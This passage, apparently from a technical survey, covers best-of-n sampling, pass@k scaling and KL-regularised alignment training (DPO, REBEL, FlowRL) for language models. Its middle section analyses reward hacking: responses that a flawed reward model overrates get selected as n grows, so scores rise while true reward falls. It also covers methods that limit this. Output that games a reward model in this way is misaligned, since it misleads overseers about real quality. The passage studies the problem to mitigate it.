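Gui and colleagues assume continuous rewards, which they consider a mild simplification given how many responses a language model can produce. Their choice of win rate as the goal matters more. They argue that it suits rewards learned from binary preferences, but concede that it is inappropriate when rewards have an absolute scale, because small and large wins should then count differently. For normally distributed rewards at n = 16, best-of-n is within 0.01 points of the best win rate but falls 8% short of the best average reward.

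Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, compare best-of-n with the usual target, the policy with the highest expected reward within a KL limit. They assume that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of scores for individual tokens. For responses of m tokens, they set n = exp(mδ), which allows δ nats of divergence per token. As m grows, the difference between the two policies' average rewards per token goes to zero, and so does the KL divergence between them per token.

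The proof uses the fact that when a policy and the target are equally far from the reference model in KL divergence, the policy's KL divergence from the target is its shortfall in reward relative to the target, divided by β. For the normal rewards in the table, this gives 0.29 nats between best-of-16 and its target, and 0.67 nats for best-of-1,000. This divergence grows with n, but more slowly than the divergence from the reference model, falling from 16% of it to 11%. The division by length is therefore essential to the theorem, which shows that the two policies agree closely per token, although their distributions over whole responses can still differ noticeably.

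The required n also grows exponentially with length. For 500 tokens, δ = 0.01 requires 148 samples and δ = 0.1 requires about 5 × 10²¹. If n stays at 16 while responses get longer, the divergence allowed per token shrinks, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Yang and colleagues also compared best-of-n with the target numerically, using random models and rewards over finite sets of responses. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence between the two stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. This is a much closer match than normally distributed rewards allow, so the result depends on how the random rewards are generated. For example, rewards that are logarithms of uniform random numbers satisfy the condition for an exact match at a suitable β.

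Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, with a reward that sums scores for neighbouring states. This setting is more realistic than independent tokens, but dynamic programming can also compute Z in it. No comparable theorem covers a transformer with a reward model that reads the whole response.

Although best-of-n is nearly optimal in KL divergence, it does not necessarily make the best use of computation. Beirami and colleagues compare it with drawing responses until one reaches a chosen reward threshold. If a fraction w of responses pass, this takes 1/w draws on average, and for continuous rewards it has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At the same KL divergence as best-of-16, the threshold method wins 92.0% of comparisons instead of 94.1%, but needs only 6.3 draws on average. With w =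 1/16, it averages 16 draws, wins 96.9% of comparisons, and for normal rewards raises the mean by 1.97 standard deviations instead of 1.77. However, its KL divergence from the reference model is also larger, at 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. The user also has to know which threshold one response in 16 will pass, and this varies between prompts.

### Tasks with a checker

When a program can verify an answer, one correct response is all that matters. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, best-of-n succeeds unless every draw fails:

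```
P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

While n is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to n, much faster than √(2 log n). Generation can also stop at the first correct answer without lowering the chance of success. With p = 1% and a limit of 100 samples, this takes about 63 samples on average.

Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of samples, and average it over the problems in a benchmark, as *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) does. The usual way to estimate it is to draw N samples per problem, with N at least k, and calculate the chance that k of them chosen at random include at least one correct sample. If 5 of 100 samples are correct, the estimate of pass@10 is 41.6%. Putting the observed 5% into the formula above would give 40.1%, and that method underestimates pass@k on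 average.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured these curves for models of that time on mathematics problems (MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite):

| Model and benchmark | Solved with one sample | Solved with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
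| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |

At the time, the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite solved 43% of the issues. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper than using a stronger model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. But the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even in 10,000 attempts.

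With equal compute, a smaller model with more samples sometimes did better than a larger model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 solved more MATH problems than the 70-billion-parameter version at every budget tested, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this comparison to training by adding a term for the number of samples to a standard formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. According to the paper, if a model will be sampled repeatedly, it is better to train a smaller model on more data than would otherwise be optimal.

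The measured curves rise much more slowly than the formula for a single problem predicts. If every SWE-bench Lite issue had a success rate of 15.9%, ten samples would solve 82% of them, but 250 samples actually solved only 56%. Brown and colleagues fitted many of their curves with log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^b, where a and b are negative constants for each model and benchmark, but the fit was poor for some curves, especially on formal proofs.

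Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slow rise to differences in difficulty between problems. On any one problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts k, which they confirm for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The average failure rate falls more slowly because the easy problems are soon solved and most of the remaining failures come from the hardest ones. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved fraction is 1/(k + 1), a power law.

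More generally, if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) for a positive b, the unsolved fraction falls as k^(−b). Halving that fraction takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, or twice as many at b = 1 and about ten times as many at b = 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power-law curve implies a tail of very hard problems. In tests on synthetic data, estimating b by fitting the distribution of success rates gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve.

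Such forecasts still depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem determine only n moments of the distribution of success rates, however many problems the benchmark contains. Suppose each problem gets one sample and half the samples succeed. Then pass@2 is 75% if every problem has a 50% success rate, but 50% if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the others. The paper accepts parametric forecasts but recommends reporting them with the full range of values that the data allow.

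A pass@k curve gives the success rate of best-of-n only if the selection method can recognise a correct answer. When the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of MATH problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in success rate over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

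## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, which may be the best response or one that the reward model overrates. Each extra sample is another chance to draw either kind. Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, begins when the true reward of the selected response falls as n grows, while its score keeps rising.

### How selection magnifies errors

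Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-n picks the sample with the highest score, and on average half of that score is noise. The average score of the chosen sample is 2.50 for best-of-16 and 4.58 for best-of-1,000, while its average true reward is 1.25 and 2.29. At every n, the gain in true reward is 71% of what a perfect reward model would give, so drawing more samples still helps.

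Rare, large errors do more harm. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of responses, whose rewards follow the same normal distribution. The other 0.1% contain a flaw that raises their score to 6, although their true reward is 0, the average.

| n | Chance of returning a flawed response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.83 | 1.74 |
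| 128 | 12% | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.99 | 1.19 |

True reward peaks near n = 130 and then falls towards 0, while the reward model's score keeps rising towards 6. The reward model ranks about 99.9% of random pairs correctly, so the flaw would barely show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the experimenters trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then applied best-of-n with the small models and recorded the gold score of the winners. With d as the square root of the KL divergence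 from the reference model, the gold score followed

```
R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
```

where a and b are positive constants fitted for each reward model. The first part, a·d, matches the square-root growth that a correct reward model gives when rewards are normally distributed. The second part is the loss from over-optimisation. Gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b).

With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the reward reaches its peak of 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or n ≈ 1,400. At n = 60,000 it is still 1.16. The decline is slow because the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

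Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training for four passes over the same data did not. A reference model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, yet its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

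The experiment used GPT-3 models and noiseless labels, and a gold reward model is itself imperfect, so the constants don't carry over to current systems. Gao and colleagues also proved that independent, normally distributed noise cannot make true reward fall as the score rises. Since the gold score did fall, the small models' errors must have had another form, such as the rare, large errors in the example above.

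How much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support remained unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation s:

```
gain in true reward ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})
```

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about any other responses. So the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM or so relevant responses, however large K is.

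The recommended divergence is about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction that are relevant, so doubling the divergence requires squaring the number of relevant comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. It is more reliable for predicting the shape of the curve than for setting a budget, because p is hard to know. Their data had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. The recommended divergence is log 300 ≈ 5.7 nats if only comparisons for the same prompt are relevant, and 12.6 nats if all of them are.

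### One term that falls with n and one that grows

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how well any selection method can perform when the reward model has a known average error. In their sample-and-evaluate setting, an algorithm can only draw responses from the reference model and see each one's probability and reward-model score. They measure its compute by the number of responses it draws.

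Let r̂ be the reward model's score and r* the true reward, both between 0 and R_max. The error of the reward model is its mean squared error on the reference model's responses:

```
ε² = E_ref[(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²]
```

Regret is the average true reward of some better policy, the comparator π_c, minus that of the algorithm. Competing with the comparator is harder if the reference model rarely produces its responses. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient

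```
C = E_c[π_c(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]
```

where E_c is the average over the comparator's responses. If the reference model solves a task 1% of the time and the comparator is the same model restricted to correct answers, then C = 100. A larger C means worse coverage. For some problems, every algorithm has a regret of at least ¼·√(C·ε²), however many samples it draws.

For best-of-n, they prove the following bound, up to a constant factor and for n somewhat larger than C:

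```
regret ≲ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε²) / n + √(n · ε²)
```

The first term covers the risk that none of the n responses is as good as the comparator's. The second covers the reward model's errors. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns is at most n·ε², and the mean absolute error is at most √n·ε.

For R_max = 1, C = 25 and ε = 0.01, and without constants and logarithms, the terms are:

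| n | Search term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which is both the search budget and the regulariser. It should be large enough to find rare good responses, but keeping the output close to the reference model, where the reward model is accurate, requires a small n.

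Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can do poorly. Its bound then shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for all algorithms shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model a thousand times more accurate would therefore cut the first by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 1,000. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-n does this badly, so a better proof could not close the gap.

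The gap closes under a stricter condition, called uniform coverage, which limits the largest ratio π_c/π_ref instead of the average, C. For example, a comparator might make nearly all of its responses twice as likely as the reference model does, but give one response a probability of 0.01%, which is 10,000 times its reference probability. C is then about 3, while the largest ratio is 10,000. On a task with right and wrong answers, a comparator restricted to correct answers has the same ratio for all of them, so the largest ratio equals C and tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

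### A target with a cheaper normaliser

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that has separate settings for the search budget and for the distance from the reference model. It replaces the KL penalty with the χ² divergence:

```
D(π) = ½ · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = ½ · (C_π − 1)
```

where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π itself. The average size of the reward model's error on responses from π is at most √(C_π·ε²), so penalising C_π directly limits the possible damage. Reinforcement learning researchers call this approach pessimism, because it treats high scores on poorly covered responses with suspicion.

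The policy that maximises expected score minus β times this divergence is

```
π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{(r̂(x, y) − λ)/β, 0}
```

The normaliser λ depends on the prompt and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. It is subtracted from the score, whereas Z divides the weight. Weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially, and responses that score below λ get zero probability.

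In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the average reward under the reference model is 0.11. If every response keeps some probability, λ is the average reward minus β, which is −0.39 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, λ would be 0.01, which is above A's reward, so A gets zero probability. Solving again with only B and C gives λ = 0.10.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
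| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| KL target, β = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| χ² target, β = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| KL target, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| χ² target, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

For real text, the algorithm estimates λ from n sampled responses by solving

```
(1/n) · Σᵢ max{(r̂(x, yᵢ) − λ)/β, 0} = 1
```

The algorithm sorts the scores, computes λ from all of them, and drops the lowest ones until λ is below every remaining score. It then uses rejection sampling to draw a response with the resulting weights, and returns an ordinary sample from the reference model if it rejects every candidate.

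Both steps need on the order of R_max/β samples, because no weight is much larger than that. Under the KL penalty, the largest weight relative to the reference model can approach exp(R_max/β), and rejection sampling needs that many draws in the worst case. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10 samples, compared with 22,026 under the KL penalty.

The task with a 1% success rate shows why λ is much easier to estimate than Z. At β = 0.1, the exact value of λ is −0.09. Fifty samples without a success give −0.10, and the resulting weights add up to 1.10 instead of 1. The same samples give an estimate of 1 for Z, but its true value is 221.

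The χ² target needs fewer trials partly because it is milder than the KL target. On this task at β = 0.1, it returns a correct answer only 11% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the KL target. At β = 0.01 the χ² target always returns a correct answer, but drawing from it takes about 100 trials, the same as for the KL target at β = 0.1. Changing the penalty does not reduce the number of trials needed to find a rare response.

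For a suitable β, Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the limit for all algorithms. In the example with C = 25 and ε = 0.01, the suitable β is ε/√C = 0.002, which requires roughly 500 samples. The guarantee also holds for any larger n. Performance can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. The best β depends on C and ε, which nobody knows in practice, so users have to tune it on data.

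The experiments used questions with right and wrong answers from grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of the MMLU knowledge test, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models in order of size. Both methods could use up to 8,192 samples per question.

| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
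|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.61 | 4.10 | 12.12 | 13.12 |
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | 0.87 | 5.61 | 12.03 | 12.44 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.61 | 7.57 | 25.41 | 16.20 |
| MMLU, InferenceTimePessimism | −0.71 | 14.29 | 24.48 | 21.12 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.32 | 15.36 | 41.74 | 21.72 |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | 3.41 | 18.36 | 41.47 | 26.72 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n gave worse answers on GSM8K than a single sample did, and the new method avoided this drop. With ArmoRM, best-of-n did slightly better than the new method on GSM8K, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error. The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six points on the other tasks, so many of the differences could be chance.

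The comparison also favours the new method, since Huang and colleagues tuned its β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. It therefore tests how well the new method protects against an excessive n, but gives little evidence about whether it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Their theory predicts little difference in that case, because each answer is either right or wrong.

### Judged by win rate, best-of-n is optimal

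Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the assumptions behind the negative result. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. Like Gui and colleagues, both authors prefer win rate to average reward when the reward model was trained on comparisons. Doubling every score doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, but it can greatly increase the mean squared error.

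They therefore measure success by the win rate against the reference model. For the reward model's error they use ε_pw, the probability that r̂ and r* disagree about which of two random responses is better, with a disagreement about a tie counting half. For coverage they use

```
E_M = E_ref[max{π_c/π_ref − M, 0}]
```

which is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of best-of-n in win rate is then at most

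```
n · ε_pw + E_n
```

Sriraman and Block also prove that, for suitably difficult problems, no algorithm can do better than the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-n reaches this limit up to a logarithmic factor when n is well chosen, but it still over-optimises when n is too large. In the example with flawed responses, ε_pw is about 0.001, and for small n the chance of returning a flawed response is about n·ε_pw, or n/1,000.

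A small change removes the decline. Instead of returning the top response, the variant draws n responses and picks one at random from the n/M with the highest scores, rounding up. With M = 16, it is ordinary best-of-16 at n = 16, and at n = 1,600 it picks at random from the top 100. Its regret is at most a constant times

```
E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/n
```

so further samples can only improve the guarantee. In the flawed-response example with M = 16, at most about 1.6% of the returned responses are flawed even for very large n, and the average true reward approaches 1.94. Best-of-1,000 achieves only 1.19. However, best-of-128 achieves 2.28, so the user gives up some reward if M is too cautious. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n doesn't matter. Their results are theorems, without experiments.

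The two papers don't contradict each other, because they assume different things about the reward model and measure different losses. If most responses have nearly equal rewards, a reward model can have a tiny squared error yet rank most pairs almost at random. It can also rank every pair correctly and have a huge squared error. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues relies on rare responses with unusually large differences in reward. Such responses strongly affect average reward but hardly change the win rate. If a policy gives a disastrous answer to 1% of prompts, its win rate drops by at most one percentage point, however bad those answers are.

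Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average reward, and that the χ² method can do arbitrarily worse than their variant in win rate. When rewards are only 0 or 1, average reward and win rate coincide, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal. Win rate seems a reasonable measure for style or helpfulness, where a slightly worse answer does little harm. For medical advice or commands to a machine, the size of the worst errors matters, so there is a stronger case for a method that limits average loss.

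### Choosing n

All of these guarantees for best-of-n depend on choosing n well, and the score can't guide the choice because it rises with n even after true reward has started to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a condition for the turning point, which it calls the hacking threshold. Let u be the quantile of a response's score and r*(u) the average true reward at that quantile. The average true reward of best-of-n is ∫ r*(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, and setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

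```
∫₀¹ r*(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0
```

Suppose a response whose reward model score is at percentile u, written as a fraction from 0 to 1, has true reward r*(u) = u − u⁹⁹. True reward then rises with the score up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the top. Average true reward is highest at n ≈ 10. It is 0.49 for a single sample, 0.82 for best-of-10, and 0.49 again for best-of-100.

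Solving the condition requires the curve r*(u), and estimating that curve requires true rewards for many responses. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) need only one response with a known outcome per prompt, such as one from a log of user feedback. They draw extra responses to estimate where each logged response ranks by score. The rank determines how much more likely best-of-n would have been to return that response, and they weight its outcome accordingly. To reduce noise, they combine the weighted outcomes with a second model's predictions in a way that prevents errors in those predictions from biasing the result.

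The simplest rule then chooses the n with the highest estimated true reward. A more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, computes a lower confidence limit on each candidate n's gain over a single sample, correcting for testing many candidates at once. It picks the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is above zero. With enough data, there is at least a 95% probability that the chosen n is no worse than a single sample.

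The tests of both rules used GSM8K, three reference models and two reward models, OASST and the more accurate Skywork, with 3,973 logged prompts and up to n = 256 candidates. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy. The harm rate is the share of 100 repetitions in which the chosen n did worse on average than a single sample.

| Reference model and reward model | Gain, n = 256 | Highest estimate: gain (harm rate) | Safe Improvement: gain (harm rate) |
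|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | 4.23 | 4.51 (0%) | 3.98 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.51 | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.50 | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | 23.71 | 22.91 (0%) | 20.57 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 15.92 | 15.07 (0%) | 14.12 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | 3.11 | 2.91 (0%) | 2.23 (0%) |

Switching the reward model from OASST to Skywork raised accuracy far more than any choice of n did. OASST helped the weakest reference model but harmed Qwen3.5-4B, which did best with a single sample. Safe Improvement avoided most of that harm but gained less where the reward model was good.

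The method's harm rates of 12% and 14% exceed the 5% that its guarantee allows in the limit of unlimited data. The weights explain much of the excess because, for continuous scores, they reduce the effective number of logged prompts to about 2/n of the total. At n = 256, that is 31 out of 3,973, and Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25. When they allowed n = 512, the harm rate for Qwen3.5-4B with OASST rose from 14% to 33%. Leaving out the second model's predictions reduced the harm rate at n ≤ 256 to 1%, but cut the gain with Skywork from 2.23 points to 0.38. The method also picks one n for all prompts, although the best n can differ between them.

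### Changing the selection rule

Several methods keep n fixed and rely less on the top score when choosing a candidate. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random with weights exp(r̂/β). Aminian and colleagues tested it on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with a separate language model judging harmlessness. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

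The protection soft best-of-n gives depends on how large the errors are relative to β. If one of 1,000 candidates has the flaw from the earlier example and scores 6, soft best-of-n returns it about 96% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 20% of the time at β = 1. A larger β also weakens selection among the sound responses. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models, compared four degrees of softness with ordinary best-of-n, using 75 candidate actions, and found only a modest benefit. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of reward-model error.

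Regularised best-of-n subtracts a penalty from each score and returns the response with the highest result. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, compared several penalties:

| Variant | Quantity it maximises | Win rate against best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| KL | r̂ + β · log π_ref(y\|x) | 14% to 50% |
| Wasserstein | r̂ − β · (average distance from the other candidates) | 49% to 62% |
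| Length | r̂ − β / (number of tokens) | 50% to 55% |

The ranges cover three sets of prompts and five reward models. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the 128 candidates, and another reward model served as the judge. The Wasserstein variant measures distance by comparing numerical summaries of the texts' meaning, so it favours responses that resemble the others.

The KL variant never beat plain best-of-n, even though Ichihara and colleagues tuned β, and the tuning always selected the smallest value they tried. Language models give short texts higher probabilities, so this penalty favours short answers whether or not they are good. The length variant favours longer answers. It did slightly better than best-of-n in most cases, but part of its advantage could come from a judge biased towards longer answers.

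The 62% came from a reward model whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.09 with the judge's. With that model, picking a response at random beat best-of-n 53% of the time, and picking the response most similar to the others, which doesn't use the reward model, beat it 57% of the time. With the most accurate reward model, whose correlations were between 0.60 and 0.75, no variant beat best-of-n more than 52% of the time on any set of prompts.

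## How training methods remove, learn or compute the normaliser

Training changes the language model itself, so that a single sample from the new model resembles a draw from the target distribution. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the target and solving for the reward gives

```
r(x, y) = β log[π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)
```

In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the target makes C about 26 times as likely as the reference model does, so C's log-ratio term is 1.63. Adding β log Z, which is 0.37, gives C's reward of 2. For A, the log-ratio term is −0.37, so the sum is 0.

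A developer who knew β log Z could train a policy π on one response at a time by minimising

```
[ r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]²
```

This pointwise loss is zero for every response when π equals π∗, so the training responses can come from any source. The reward and the two probabilities are easy to compute, and only β log Z is hard. This term is the same for every response to a prompt, so training methods cancel it by comparing two responses, learn it with a second network, estimate it from a few samples, or change the reward so that a formula gives its value.

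### Cancelling Z with pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) cancels it. Rafailov and colleagues remark that Z is "still expensive to estimate" even after a reward model has been trained. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) appears in both:

```
r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π∗(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π∗(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]
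```

Putting the trainable policy π in place of π∗ and inserting this difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

```
L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )
```

Training starts with π = π_ref, where the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training then doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. No step requires a reward model or a new sample.

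The normaliser cancels only when both responses are to the same prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would leave the term β log[Z(x₁)/Z(x₂)]. For two tasks with pass-or-fail rewards and success rates of 50% and 1%, this term is 0.39 at β = 0.1, a large error when rewards run from 0 to 1.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on the implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref). It is largest when r̂ is much higher for the rejected response, and shrinks towards zero as r̂ becomes much higher for the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

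The implicit reward also has a normaliser of exactly one, because π_ref · exp(r̂/β) equals π, and a language model's probabilities add up to one. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward gives an equivalent reward whose normaliser is one. DPO searches only among such rewards, and the softmax at each token keeps the probabilities summing to one throughout training.

### What pairs leave undetermined

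A preference label records which response is better, but not by how much or whether either is good. A pair of programs that pass 100% and 90% of their tests gets the same label as a pair that pass 10% and 0%. Matrenok and colleagues point out that both responses in a pair may be better than what the current model writes, but the loss still pushes their probabilities in opposite directions.

Preference pairs also don't determine how much probability goes to responses outside the pairs. Suppose the preference data for the three-response example compare only A and B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, and at β = 0.5 it is lowest when the ratio of B to A is 0.74. The target has this ratio, with 43% for A, 31% for B and 26% for C. A policy that gives them 0.575%, 0.425% and 99% has the same ratio, and so the same loss. C is the best answer in this example, but the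 loss would be the same if it were nonsense.

Preference training often lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier work that links this to probability shifting towards responses outside the training data, which can make long training unstable.

REBEL, a method from 2024, keeps more of the reward. As Matrenok and colleagues describe it, REBEL fits the difference in log-ratios to the numerical difference in rewards:

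```
[ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) ]²
```

Z cancels as in DPO, but a 100-point gap in test results now has a stronger effect than a 10-point gap. The method needs a numerical reward for each response. The loss still depends only on differences between the two responses, so lowering both log-ratios by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

### Learning the normaliser with a network

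The pointwise loss can replace β log Z with a value function V(x), which a network computes from the prompt alone. DRO, another method from 2024, trains this network together with the policy. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the training responses to that prompt. This average equals β log Z once the policy reaches the target.

If each prompt has only one response, joint training can also reach zero loss without improving the policy, because V(x) can match the recorded reward exactly while the policy stays equal to the reference model. To avoid this, the value network has to learn patterns that hold across prompts instead of memorising each prompt's reward. Matrenok and colleagues argue that joint training gives up the simplicity and stability of methods such as DPO. They did not test DRO, which had no public implementation.

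Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a policy on mathematics and programming with a learned normaliser Z_φ. A three-layer network computes Z_φ from the average of the language model's internal states for the prompt. Without later adjustments, the loss is

```
[ log Z_φ(x) + log π(y|x) − 15 · r̂(x, y) − log π_ref(y|x) ]²
```

where r̂ is now the reward minus the average for eight responses to the prompt, divided by their standard deviation. The factor of 15 corresponds to β = 1/15.

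How much harm a wrong estimate does depends on where the training responses come from. Let δ be the true β log Z minus the estimate. On a fixed set of stored responses, the pointwise loss is zero only if

```
π(y|x) = π∗(y|x) · exp(δ/β)
```

At β = 0.1, an estimate that is 0.07 too low therefore doubles the loss's target probability for every stored response, and one that is 0.07 too high halves it. Because probabilities must sum to one, the total probability of responses outside the data must fall in the first case and rise in the second.

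If the responses are fresh samples from the current policy, the error drops out of the average update:

```
E_π[δ · ∇ log π(y|x)] = δ · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = 0
```

The model's probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The estimate of the normaliser therefore acts as a baseline, a number that reinforcement learning methods subtract from the reward to reduce noise without changing the average direction of the update. A bad estimate makes training noisier but does not change its goal. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues prove that their squared loss has the same expected gradient as minimising the KL divergence to the target.

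FlowRL's full version weakens this protection. To prevent unstable updates on responses of up to 8,000 tokens, Zhu and colleagues divide both log-probabilities by the response length |y|. Setting the new loss to zero gives

```
log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = |y| · (15 · r̂(x, y) − log Z_φ(x))
```

so the effective β is 1/(15|y|), and Z_φ no longer estimates the normaliser of the usual target. Errors in Z_φ no longer cancel either, because the gradient for each response now carries a factor of 1/|y|. Overestimating log Z_φ pushes the policy towards longer responses, and underestimating it pushes towards shorter ones.

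Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL achieves average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt. FlowRL differs from both methods in its objective, length scaling and learned normaliser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning Z.

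### Estimating it from eight samples

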